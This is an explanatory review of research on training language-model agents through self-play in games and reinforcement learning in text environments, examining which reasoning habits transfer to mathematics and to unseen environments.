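Some games favor one side, as tic-tac-toe favors the player who moves first. Liu and colleagues therefore subtracted from each result a running average for that game and that side. If first players have lately averaged +0.3 and second players −0.3, a win, which scores +1, gets an advantage of +0.7 for the first player and +1.3 for the second.

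Without this correction, the model gradually stopped reasoning and wrote only its move, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. Apparently a habit learned in games can carry over to mathematics, though here the habit was answering without reasoning.

With the correction, average scores over eight tests rose for all six models in the table. Six of the tests consist of mathematics problems, and the others are MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For comparison, Liu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to make each model imitate 25,000 winning games by Qwen3-32B, a much larger model.

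| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 74.3 | 71.9 | 75.3 |

(The last row averages the eight separate scores, because the averages printed in the paper don't match them.)

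The result for Qwen3-4B-Base was stable across three runs with different random seeds. Self-play averaged 44.5 and imitation 39.6, each plus or minus about half a point. Doubling the number of games to imitate made no difference. Training only on Kuhn Poker, a game with six possible deals, gave 43.4, so most of the gain came from that game.

### Case analysis in poker and in algebra

To find out which habits the model used, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 look for recurring patterns in the reasoning from both domains. Three stood out: splitting a problem into cases, calculating expected values, and recognizing patterns. GPT-4.1 then searched for them in 290 games of Kuhn Poker and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, it found them at these rates:

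| Habit | Share of games | Share of mathematics solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case analysis | 72% | 71% |
| Pattern recognition | 35% | 45% |
| Expected-value calculation | 78% | 28% |

In one poker hand, the opponent had bet and the model held a card that could not win. The model compared its two options and folded, because folding would lose one chip and calling would lose two.

In a mathematics problem, the model had to find whole numbers m and n such that m² + 2·3ⁿ = m(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1). It tried each n from 0 to 5. For n = 3, the equation becomes m² + 54 = 15m, which gives m = 6 or 9. For n = 5, it found m = 9 or 54. These solutions are correct, but the printed reasoning includes no argument ruling out larger values of n.

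The two pieces of reasoning look alike, but the percentages compare games with mathematics at the same late stage of training. The comparison that matters is between the model's mathematics before and after it trained on games. The table would look the same if the model had already split 71% of mathematics problems into cases before it played any games. Expected-value calculation has a low rate in mathematics, probably simply because most problems don't involve chance.

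Liu and colleagues track how a model's answers to one mathematics problem change during training. The problem asks the model to round three ages from the history of the universe. An early version answered in continuous text, and later versions wrote "Case 1", "Case 2" and "Case 3". These cases are just the three parts of the question, so the change may be only in layout.

A habit can also carry over and still be applied incorrectly. In one example of expected-value reasoning, the model had to find the average of A + BC + DEF over all orderings of six numbers. It multiplied the average of B by the average of C to get the average of BC. That would be correct if B and C were independent, but each ordering uses every number once, so the value of B affects which values are left for C.

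### How much of the gain is format?

Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base probably lost many games by writing moves that the environment couldn't accept. The average game lasted 1.69 moves, although nobody can win tic-tac-toe in fewer than five. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model won 17.5% of tic-tac-toe games and 21.5% of poker games, while a policy that picked moves at random won 24.5% and 31.3%.

Self-play would soon correct this. That could also help directly in mathematics, because in *SPIRAL*'s examples the model puts both its moves and its mathematical answers inside the same "boxed" command.

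The differences between models support the same conclusion. The three base models gained between 8 and 10.5 points, while the three that developers had already trained to follow instructions or to reason gained between 1 and 2. Having less room for improvement can't fully explain the smaller gains, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with a lower score than any base model and still gained only 2 points.

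But several comparisons suggest that learning the answer format does not explain all of the gain. On GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, the untrained base model scored about 10 points lower than it did after self-play, even though it saw worked examples before each question that should have shown it how to answer.

Imitation provides a stricter comparison, because copying 25,000 well-played games should teach the format thoroughly. It raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score by 5.7 points, and self-play raised it by a further 4.8. The extra gain is a better estimate of what self-play taught beyond format, though it may be too high, because imitation lowered the scores of two of the other models and may have done some damage here too.

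Liu and colleagues also trained the model to play Kuhn Poker against fixed opponents. These runs used the same rules and commands as self-play.

| Training on Kuhn Poker | AMC-23 (mathematics) | MMLU-Pro | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 47.2 | 34.0 |
| Against Mistral | 31.6 | 43.6 | 29.6 |
| Against Gemini | 29.8 | 55.5 | 33.4 |
| Self-play | 61.2 | 57.7 | 43.4 |

The model that trained against Gemini had clearly mastered the interface, since it won 62.5% of its games by the end. But its score on AMC-23, a set of high-school competition problems, fell by more than 12 points, so learning to produce legal moves is not enough to improve at mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, this model gained 8.3 points, compared with 10.5 through self-play, so the gain on that test may have little to do with habits that only self-play develops.

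In another comparison, reinforcement learning on 12,000 mathematics problems raised the average to 46.0, only 1.5 points above self-play on games. The model should by then have fully learned the right format for answering mathematics questions, but adding self-play raised the average again, to 48.1. An equally long extra round of mathematics might have done the same. Training on games first and mathematics second gave 46.5. Most of what the model learned from the games seems to overlap with what it learned from the mathematics problems.

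Longer output is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the model's reasoning fell from 4,061 tokens per move before training to 2,032 at the end. The model may instead have learned to finish in time, which would raise its score on any test with a length limit. Liu and colleagues report these lengths for games but not for mathematics.

The most useful missing control is a training run that rewards legal, readable moves regardless of who wins. If such a run raised the mathematics score by five points, format would account for about half of the gain. Researchers would also need to count the unreadable and unfinished answers on the mathematics tests before and after self-play.

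### Rewarding reasoning that looks transferable

A win at poker strengthens a rule such as "a king beats a queen" as much as a comparison of expected values. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, tried to favor the kind of reasoning that would also be useful elsewhere. They used the same three games and Qwen3-4B-Base, and had GPT-4 grade the reasoning in a sample of games. The grades changed the advantage from self-play:

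new advantage = game advantage × φ + 0.2 × ψ

The grade φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how transferable the reasoning looks. GPT-4 gives a high grade for general concepts, clear structures such as case analysis, and appeals to principle. "I have the lowest card and the opponent bet" would score close to 0, while a comparison of expected values would score close to 1. The other grade, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning develops over the game by getting deeper, adapting to the opponent and building on earlier conclusions.

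The formula has a side effect that is easy to miss. Take a win with a game advantage of +1 and a loss with −1:

| Result | General reasoning that develops (φ = 1, ψ = 1) | Game-specific reasoning that doesn't (φ = 0, ψ = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Win | +1.2 | −0.2 |
| Loss | −0.8 | −0.2 |

In a lost game, training discourages general reasoning more than game-specific reasoning, because φ also multiplies the negative advantage. If general reasoning wins exactly half the time, the φ terms cancel, and only ψ consistently pushes training toward better reasoning.

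Removing ψ reduced the scores. On AMC-23, the full method scored 60%, compared with 52.5% without ψ, 50% for the untrained model and 45% for Feng and colleagues' own run of *SPIRAL*. On AIME 2024, it solved 20% of the problems, compared with 13.3% without ψ and 10% for the untrained model. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, it scored 77.9%, about 10 points above the untrained model.

The competition results rest on very few questions. The gains over the untrained model are three of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 and four of the 40 on AMC-23. The *SPIRAL* result also suggests that the scores are noisy or that such training is hard to reproduce. Self-play raised the AMC-23 score by 19 points in the original work, which averaged 32 attempts per problem, but the rerun with the official code ended 5 points below the untrained model.

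There is better evidence that the style of reasoning changed. Five people rated how general the reasoning was in 50 games, on a scale from 1 to 5. The untrained model averaged 2.48, *SPIRAL* 3.24 and the full method 4.06. Grades from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash also matched GPT-4's fairly well, so the reward does not just reflect how one model grades. But the ratings only cover reasoning in games. A model rewarded for sounding general will learn to do so, which may or may not help it solve equations.

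### Learning to ask good questions

A tic-tac-toe player can see the whole board, but other games train an agent to gather information. In Twenty Questions, a player considering 1,000 possible topics can identify the right one with ten questions if each question halves the list. Asking "Is it a glove?" would usually eliminate only one topic. By the entropy formula used earlier for rewards, the halving question yields 1 bit of information and the glove question about 0.01 bits.

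Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, built ten groups of tasks in which an agent has to gather information:

- guessing a topic, a city, a five-letter word (Wordle) or a four-digit code (Mastermind)
- finding ships or avoiding mines on a hidden grid (Battleship and Minesweeper)
- diagnosing a customer's problem or solving a murder mystery
- working out the rule that changes one row of cells into another
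- finding which of several options pays out most often, known as a bandit problem

These tasks require more domain knowledge than the games in *SPIRAL*. Guessing a city requires some geography, and helping a customer with a refrigerator requires knowing something about how refrigerators fail. The case for transferable habits therefore depends on testing the agent on task groups it never trained on.

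The method, PAPRIKA, is not strictly reinforcement learning, because the model doesn't generate new rollouts as it improves. For most training tasks, Tajwar and colleagues sampled 20 attempts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with settings that encouraged variety. For each task, they paired the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns with a randomly chosen one that had failed or taken much longer. Choosing the quickest success favors agents that ask informative questions.

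They fine-tuned the model on 17,181 of the successful attempts and then trained it on 5,260 pairs using a form of direct preference optimization (DPO). For each pair, DPO increases this quantity:

log(P(better) ÷ P₀(better)) − log(P(worse) ÷ P₀(worse))

P is the probability that the model now gives to the agent's side of a rollout, and P₀ is the probability that a frozen earlier copy gives it. Only the difference between the better and worse rollouts counts, so it can grow even while the better rollout becomes less likely, as long as the worse one's probability falls faster. To prevent this, Tajwar and colleagues also included some ordinary fine-tuning on the better rollouts.

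When the model trained on all ten groups, its average success rate rose by 47% of its original value, and it needed fewer turns on average.

A model trained only on the other nine task groups raised its success rate on the bandit problem from 42.25% to 62.25%. In this problem, the agent can try the options 20 times and then must name the best one. A good strategy is to abandon poor options quickly and spend the remaining tries on the leading ones. Knowledge of cities, words or refrigerators doesn't help here, and none of the training tasks looked much like a bandit problem. This result is the clearest sign in these experiments that a habit of gathering information can carry over to new tasks.

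They repeated the test with other groups left out. Success improved for all the groups they show, though barely for Mastermind. This is odd because the training tasks included Wordle, which also involves guessing a hidden sequence and learning which parts are right. How similar two tasks look to a person doesn't always predict how much training a model on one will help it with the other.

Some of the 20-point gain could still come from the agent making fewer formatting errors. In the groups where a program provides the feedback, including the bandit problem, an answer in the wrong format counts as a failure. Counting these errors before and after training would show how much of the gain comes from avoiding them. Format seems less of a concern here than with a base model, because the starting model could already follow instructions. Its score on IFEval, which tests that ability, barely changed,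 from 84.4 to 85.4.

Scores on other standard tests also stayed about the same. With training, the model's score went from 24.6 to 25.3 on hard mathematics problems and from 46.7 to 46.2 on MMLU-Pro. Asking good questions apparently helped when the model could ask for missing information, but not when the problem already contained everything it needed. A specific habit fits these results better than a general improvement in reasoning does.

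### Using a failed attempt

In Minesweeper, clicking on a mine loses the game but reveals the location of one mine, which is useful if the agent gets another try on the same board. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the failed attempt a reward of zero, so it doesn't encourage the agent to use failed attempts to gather information.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, changed this by training agents on up to three attempts in a row. Their method, LaMer, starts every attempt from the same position and stops after a success. After each failure, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt. It then sees its earlier actions and reflections when it tries again. An attempt gets credit for later success as well as its own:

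credit = own reward + γ × reward of the next attempt + γ² × reward of the one after

Success earns 10 points, and γ, the discount factor between attempts, is normally 0.6. If the agent fails twice and then succeeds, the three attempts receive 3.6, 6 and 10 points, ignoring a further discount for steps within an attempt. Training also rewards each reflection based on what happens in the next attempt.

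The value of γ determines whether exploring is worthwhile. Suppose an agent can either guess, with a 50% chance of success each time, or spend its first attempt exploring and then succeed 95% of the time. With γ at 0.6, guessing earns 6.95 points on average and exploring earns 5.87. With γ at 0.9, guessing earns 8.26 and exploring earns 8.93. In the experiments, 0.6 worked best in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the web shop, while 0.9 helped in MineSweeper, where the agent has the most to gain from finding hidden information.

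Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B separately in each environment and compared LaMer with GiGPO, a relative of GRPO and the strongest ordinary method they tried. Both methods used the same number of rollouts per update, but LaMer took about twice as long because its attempts must run one after another. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Training and test | Sokoban | MineSweeper | WebShop |
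|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL, first attempt | 41.6 | 52.0 | 73.4 |
| Ordinary RL, within three attempts | 44.1 | 55.1 | 75.2 |
| Ordinary RL, within three attempts, with memory of earlier ones | 47.9 | 60.4 | 74.0 |
| LaMer, first attempt | 42.4 | 44.1 | 67.8 |
| LaMer, within three attempts | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

Within three attempts, LaMer's lead over ordinary training was 11.8 points in Sokoban, 19.3 in MineSweeper and 13.9 in WebShop. (The abstract swaps the last two figures.) Seeing the earlier attempts could explain part of this lead, but ordinary agents given the same kind of memory were still 8 to 15 points behind. They made little use of the information about their mistakes, so LaMer seems to have taught its agents to use it.

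Format is less likely to explain the gains here than in *SPIRAL*, because both sets of agents trained with the same commands and the ordinarily trained agents did at least as well on first attempts in two of the three environments. LaMer's extra successes came on the second and third attempts. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct also did better with LaMer, reaching 65.6% in MineSweeper within three attempts, compared with 42.2% after ordinary training. Its first attempts improved too, so in that case the gain did not come only from recovering after failed attempts.

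The reflections helped most in Sokoban and least in WebShop. When the agents could see only their earlier actions, they solved 34.8% of tasks in Sokoban, 69.5% in MineSweeper and 89.3% in WebShop. With only the reflections, they solved 56.4%, 80.5% and 92.8%, which is better than with both. Short notes may be easier to use than a full record, but it is unclear whether they help by being correct. In one MineSweeper reflection, the agent recommends a cell because it is not next to any revealed cell, then mentions the number in a revealed cell right next to it.

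In MineSweeper and WebShop, LaMer's agents did worse on their first attempt than ordinary agents, having learned to use it partly to explore. This habit makes sense when a failed attempt has no lasting consequences, as in a game that can be restarted, but it may be harmful when failure affects someone, such as a customer who receives the wrong shoes.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the agents on harder and unfamiliar tasks. Both kinds of agent did worse when the board had more boxes or mines than in training, but LaMer's agent stayed ahead, by 10 points on the hardest Sokoban boards and 5 on the hardest MineSweeper boards. In ALFWorld, the agents trained on four kinds of household task and were tested on two new ones. LaMer's agent succeeded on 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for the ordinary agent. On tasks that involved moving two objects, it succeeded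 on 50.2%, compared with 36.0%.

Those are large gains, but the new tasks take place in the same kind of house and use mostly the same commands. Cooling something in a fridge is also similar to heating something in a microwave, which both agents had practised. No LaMer agent had to explore or recover outside the environment it trained in.

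## What carries over to unseen environments

In early 2026, two groups went further than LaMer's held-out tests by training agents in one environment and testing them in others. Xi and colleagues found small average gains in the new environments, while Liu and colleagues, in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found losses.

### Five environments, one at a time

Xi and colleagues used the web shop, the ALFWorld household and three other environments. In SearchQA, the agent answers questions with the help of a search engine. In TextCraft, it makes items from the game Minecraft by typing commands. In BabyAI, it moves around a grid of rooms and follows orders such as "go to the yellow ball". They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in each environment separately, then tested every trained model in all five. These are the scores of the 7-billion-parameter model, rounded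 to one decimal place:

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

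The agents gained between 15 and 65 points in the environments where they trained and an average of 3.44 points in held-out environments. The 3-billion-parameter model gained between 18 and 79 points where it trained and 3.32 elsewhere. Of the 40 held-out scores across the two model sizes, 28 rose and 12 fell.

Scores in TextCraft and BabyAI rose in all 16 held-out tests, while those in SearchQA and ALFWorld hardly changed on average. Xi and colleagues suggest this is because TextCraft and BabyAI rely less on background knowledge, and because SearchQA and ALFWorld accept only exact actions and give little feedback. ALFWorld, for example, answers every invalid command with "Nothing happens."

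The paper's list of environment properties doesn't explain why training in other environments always helped in TextCraft but did harm in ALFWorld in five cases out of eight. The two match on all five properties. Both have sparse rewards and strict commands, and neither lists the valid actions, needs world knowledge, or has structured observations. One difference not on the list is that TextCraft has three commands and ALFWorld has thirteen. An agent with good habits but no practice has more ways to write an invalid command in ALFWorld, though nobody has tested whether this is the cause.

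### From a search engine to a shop

Training in SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score by 18.48 points, the largest held-out gain in the study. Xi and colleagues compare two rollouts of the same shopping task. The untrained model pasted the whole request into the search bar, got many irrelevant products and chose one from the wrong category. The model trained in SearchQA searched for the key details, found the relevant information in the long result pages and bought the right item.

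Reducing a request to its key terms makes sense with almost any search tool, so this looks like a habit rather than domain knowledge. However, it transferred between two environments that both have a search command, which is about the easiest kind of transfer.

If a shared habit of searching explains the gain, training in WebShop should also help in SearchQA, but it added only about 2 points at either model size. Scoring may be part of the reason. WebShop gives partial credit for an imperfect purchase, while SearchQA accepts only an exact match with the reference answer, so better searching doesn't raise the SearchQA score unless the final answer also matches.

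### An agent used to a list of actions

BabyAI training instead cut the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. Every BabyAI observation includes a list of available actions, such as "turn left" or "go to red ball 1". Xi and colleagues think the agent came to rely on this interface convention, planned less as a result, and carried the habit over to environments without such a list, where it failed to produce valid actions.

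Training in BabyAI lowered a model's WebShop score after each of three different first stages, so the loss doesn't look like an accident of one training run. The score fell from 38.30 to 23.00 when the model had first trained in TextCraft, and from 34.31 to 25.68 when it had first trained in ALFWorld. A model that had first trained in SearchQA lost much less, falling from 47.07 to 44.36, perhaps because it had already learned to search well.

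But two results don't fit this explanation. The 3B model's WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36 after BabyAI training, although it had trained with the same lists. The 7B model also improved slightly in TextCraft and ALFWorld, which, like WebShop, don't list actions. Reliance on a list might still contribute, but something about WebShop, or about how the 7B model behaves there, must matter too.

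### Repeated searches and other failures

In a third case, an agent trained in ALFWorld was tested in SearchQA. When its first search failed, it kept sending nearly the same query and giving the same answers until it ran out of turns. An agent trained in SearchQA also failed at first but made its queries more specific and recovered. Xi and colleagues conclude that the habit of refining a search is hard to learn in other environments.

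That seems right, but the case doesn't show that ALFWorld training caused the repetition. The comparison is with an agent trained in SearchQA, and the untrained model might have repeated itself just as much. ALFWorld training changed the SearchQA score by less than 2 points at both sizes, which suggests that it neither taught nor removed the habit.

GPT-5-mini sorted failed rollouts into eight types. Confirmation bias, in which an agent becomes sure that it has found an answer or completed a step and stops checking, made up more than 10% of failures in every setting. In SearchQA, more than a fifth of failures came from guessing or inventing information instead of searching, whether or not the agent had trained there. In WebShop, contradictions and forgotten steps made up 4.3% of failures by agents trained there and 21.9% by agents trained elsewhere.

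The WebShop percentages understate the difference, because agents trained in other environments also failed far more often. Treating the 7B model's scores as success rates gives a rough estimate: contradictions and forgotten steps caused about 0.6% of rollouts to fail for the agent trained in WebShop and about 15% for the others. Because the analysis covers only trained agents, it can't show whether training made them overconfident, as Xi and colleagues suggest, or whether the models were already overconfident before training. But it shows that rewarding success in one environment was not enough to make checking reliable, even in that environment.

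### Higher scores in training, lower scores elsewhere

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory where the agent does tasks such as testing whether a substance conducts electricity. They ran every experiment three times with different random seeds.

Llama almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so its scores there were too low to show whether training elsewhere reduced them. Liu and colleagues therefore prepared two starting models. The first, called the lightly trained model here, had 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop. The second had supervised fine-tuning on expert rollouts from SciWorld, mixed with rollouts that the lightly trained model had produced in ALFWorld and WebShop. They compare this fine-tuning to mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning that gives a model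 knowledge of chosen domains.

The table shows success rates in percent, with scores in the training environment in brackets.

| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly trained, at the start | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | – |
| after ALFWorld | (73.0) | 15.2 | 14.0 | – |
| after WebShop | 10.8 | (58.0) | 12.8 | – |
| after Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | (48.5) | – |
| Mid-trained, at the start | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
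| after ALFWorld | (82.5) | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| after WebShop | 17.0 | (67.0) | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| after Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | (49.8) | 13.0 |
| after SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | (38.2) |

Sixteen of the 18 held-out scores fell, and the average change was a loss of 6 points. Liu and colleagues therefore asked which training environments lower held-out scores the least.

### Long observations and hard problems

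For the mid-trained model, training in SciWorld best preserved scores in other environments, followed by Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. Two properties seemed to explain the order.

State information richness is the amount of information an agent must process at each step, which Liu and colleagues measured as the average length of an observation in characters. Planning complexity is the difficulty of making a plan with many steps. To measure it, they had the mid-trained model attempt tasks with a limit of 50 steps and averaged the number of steps it took, counting every failure as 50.

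| Environment | Characters per observation | Average rollout length | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 1 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 2 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 4 |

Training on long observations should teach an agent to pick out what matters, and training on hard problems should teach it to break them down and correct its course. Both habits should be useful in other environments. WebShop requires the first habit but little of the second, because the agent mostly goes through products until one fits. ALFWorld requires more planning but has short observations.

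Rollout length is a crude measure of complexity. Failures count as 50 steps, so it depends mostly on how often the model fails. If the model succeeded about as often in these rollouts as in the table of scores, its successful rollouts took about 7 steps in Sokoban, 8 in WebShop and 13 or 14 in the other two environments. Sokoban therefore counts as complex because the model often failed at it, rather than because its solutions were long.

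Observation length also depends partly on how the environment is presented. The Sokoban puzzles have one box on a six-by-six grid, which fits in a few lines as a map. Liu and colleagues instead listed the coordinates of every wall, because Llama made no real progress with the map. With four environments and two properties, it is also easy to find some explanation for any ranking. Liu and colleagues call this part of their evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

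### Sokoban, ALFWorld and the laboratory

The mid-trained model scored higher in SciWorld after training on Sokoban (13.0) than after training on ALFWorld (10.0), even though ALFWorld is much more like SciWorld. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve walking between rooms, opening things and moving objects by text command, while Sokoban shares only the text format. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that realism and surface similarity matter less than long observations and difficult planning.

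Training on either WebShop or Sokoban lowered the model's score on this target from its initial 18.0. WebShop training lowered it slightly less, to 13.8, even though WebShop had the lowest planning complexity of the four. For this one target, the order fits observation length better than planning complexity.

The similarity between the two environments might even have done harm, though Liu and colleagues did not test this. ALFWorld gives the agent complete commands to copy, such as "go to drawer 3", while SciWorld gives it templates such as "move OBJ to OBJ" and a separate list of objects to fill in. An agent used to copying complete commands could write SciWorld commands that look valid but aren't.

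They did test a simpler explanation, that the ALFWorld agent may have lost more elsewhere because training had changed it more. ALFWorld training had raised the training score by 60.6 points, and Sokoban training by only 35.7. They therefore trained the Sokoban agent for twice as long, until its training score had risen by 68.4 points. With the two gains now similar, the Sokoban agent still scored higher than the ALFWorld agent in WebShop (36.9 against 30.5), but its SciWorld score fell to 9.7, which eliminated its advantage over the ALFWorld agent's 10.0.

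*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), by contrast, credits realism with part of its agents' improvement in other environments. It trained them on tasks modelled on professional work, but those tasks were also varied and came with detailed scoring rules written by experts, so the improvement can't be attributed to realism alone.

### Adding irrelevant detail

A direct test is to change one property of the environment and leave the rest as it is. Liu and colleagues lengthened the observations by adding text unrelated to the goal. In ALFWorld, they mentioned extra objects with trivial descriptions, such as a cracked mug or a greasy pan. In WebShop, they inserted advertisements and irrelevant products. About half the rollouts received the extra text, and the tasks, actions and rewards stayed the same.

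The change made little difference in the training environments, so it did not work just by slowing learning down. Elsewhere, 11 of 15 scores rose, 3 fell and 1 stayed the same, with an average gain of just under 3 points. The largest gains were in WebShop and ALFWorld:

| Starting model | Trained in | Tested in | Normal observations | With irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly trained | Sokoban | WebShop | 15.0 | 24.8 |
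| Mid-trained | WebShop | ALFWorld | 17.0 | 25.8 |
| Lightly trained | ALFWorld | WebShop | 15.2 | 23.8 |
| Lightly trained | WebShop | ALFWorld | 10.8 | 17.8 |

This is the paper's best evidence because it comes from an intervention rather than a ranking of four environments. It suggests that agents can learn to ignore what doesn't matter and use that habit in other environments. It also fits the failures Xi and colleagues saw in WebShop, where agents trained in other environments lost track of what they had done.

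However, the added text mainly prevented losses rather than raising scores. Only one of the 15 scores, the mid-trained model's 25.8 in ALFWorld, ended above its starting value. Random detail may also help simply by stopping the model from memorizing the exact wording of its training observations. As *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) points out, Liu and colleagues changed only the richness of observations, so the evidence for an effect of planning complexity is still correlational.

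### What happens without written reasoning

Agents in these experiments normally wrote out their reasoning before each action. Liu and colleagues also trained and tested agents with reasoning switched off. This was often harmless in the training environment. The lightly trained model reached 77.0% in ALFWorld without reasoning and 73.0% with it, and the mid-trained model did much better in Sokoban without it.

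Removing reasoning could sharply lower scores outside the training environment. After ALFWorld training, the mid-trained model succeeded in 30.5% of WebShop tasks with reasoning and 1.0% without. After Sokoban training, removing reasoning cut its ALFWorld score from 20.0 to 9.2 and its WebShop score from 34.0 to 25.8. The exception was testing in Sokoban, where agents trained in WebShop or SciWorld did somewhat better without reasoning.

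Liu and colleagues think that a model without written reasoning learns shortcuts from situation to action that work only where it learned them. An agent that reasons can apply general habits, such as reminding itself of the goal or comparing its options, in any environment, even if the commands are new. But Liu and colleagues don't report how the starting models performed without reasoning. Some of the drop may have been there before training, because an unfamiliar task is harder for a model that has to act immediately.

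### Mid-training protects what it covers

Earlier training also affected how much the two starting models lost in other environments when trained further. Sokoban training cut the lightly trained model's WebShop score by more than half, from 34.4 to 15.0, while the mid-trained model's score fell only 4.3 points, from 38.3 to 34.0. WebShop training lowered the lightly trained model's ALFWorld score by 15.0 points and the mid-trained model's by 4.9.

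Mid-training had covered both of those environments but not Sokoban, where the pattern reversed. After training in WebShop or ALFWorld, the lightly trained model did about as well in Sokoban as before, while the mid-trained model fell from 14.1 to 9.0 and 9.8, respectively. The reversal needs more evidence than the earlier pattern because Sokoban is the only environment that mid-training left out, and scores there are low.

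The mid-training data included the model's own rollouts from ALFWorld and WebShop, and Liu and colleagues had not removed the failed ones. These rollouts could hardly teach the model to play better than it already did, but they may have helped just by making it familiar with how the two environments respond.

Reinforcement learning seems to preserve a model's performance in environments it has already trained in. Xi and colleagues trained a 7B model in one environment and then in another, for all 20 ordered pairs. Its score in the first environment fell by only 2 points on average, and never by more than 9.25. Scores in environments it had not trained in could fall much further. A model trained in ALFWorld scored 72.91 in BabyAI, but only 49.65 after further training in WebShop.

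### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies include WebShop and ALFWorld, so their results can be compared directly. Xi and colleagues found that training on ALFWorld raised WebShop scores by about 6 points at both model sizes, but Liu and colleagues found that it lowered them by 19 points for the lightly trained model and 8 points for the mid-trained one.

The most likely reason is that the models had different starting points. The Qwen models had not trained in any of these environments, so they had little to forget and could still learn basics that every environment rewards, such as giving one valid action per turn. The Llama models had already trained in the shop. The original Llama almost never succeeded there, so the lightly trained model's 34.4% came from 20 steps of training, and the two largest losses in the study are losses of this new skill. A "held-out" score that falls this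 way reflects forgetting as much as failure to transfer.

Forgetting recent training can't be the full explanation, because the lightly trained model also lost 15 points in ALFWorld, where it had never trained. Differences between the model families may also matter. In the number game described earlier, Qwen already showed useful habits that Llama lacked, so reinforcement learning had more of them to strengthen.

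Xi and colleagues' results also benefit from their scoring and choice of environments. An agent that learns to finish its purchases, even poor ones, scores higher with their partial credit but not with a strict success rate. Most of their positive results came from TextCraft and BabyAI, which the other study doesn't include. Without those two as test environments, the average held-out gain drops to 2.0 points for the 3B model and 0.8 for the 7B model.

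Lists of valid actions don't explain the disagreement, though Xi and colleagues blame them for the BabyAI agent's collapse. Liu and colleagues gave their agents such lists in all four environments, so depending on the lists shouldn't have lowered scores, but scores fell anyway. Training one model in one set of environments, with and without earlier practice, would show how much the starting point matters.

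### When the interface stays the same

In both studies, moving to a new environment changed the commands and feedback as well as the subject. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, kept the interface fixed. Their agent, based on Qwen3-8B, always worked in a terminal, typing shell commands and reading the output. They sorted the tasks into eight categories and, after supervised fine-tuning, used reinforcement learning on only two, debugging and system administration.

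| Category | Before RL | After RL on two categories |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging (trained) | 43.5% | 52.2% |
| Systems (trained) | 26.2% | 46.4% |
| Building software | 34.4% | 45.9% |
| Data | 29.2% | 47.7% |
| Graphs | 28.1% | 53.1% |
| Numerical | 45.5% | 57.6% |
| Security | 21.9% | 46.9% |
| Text | 44.4% | 55.6% |

After training on two categories, scores in the six untrained categories rose by 17 points on average, slightly more than in the two trained ones. Training on all eight raised the overall score to 53.9%, compared with 49.2% when training on two. Yao and colleagues also tracked six habits and found that they changed in both trained and untrained categories.

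The contrast with gains of 3 points suggests that unfamiliar interfaces are a large part of why habits don't carry over. The comparison isn't clean, because the tasks all came from one synthetic collection and the agent had already seen a wide range of terminal work during fine-tuning. By the definitions used here, the tasks are closer to unseen tasks in a familiar environment than to a held-out environment. The test set also has only about 300 tasks, so the figures for single categories are rough.

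Training in many environments at once might avoid the problem. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, varying one part of the training data at a time. They measured error as −log(success rate) and fitted a curve in which the error that training can remove is proportional to D^−α, where D is the amount of the part being varied. A larger α means that this error falls faster as D increases.

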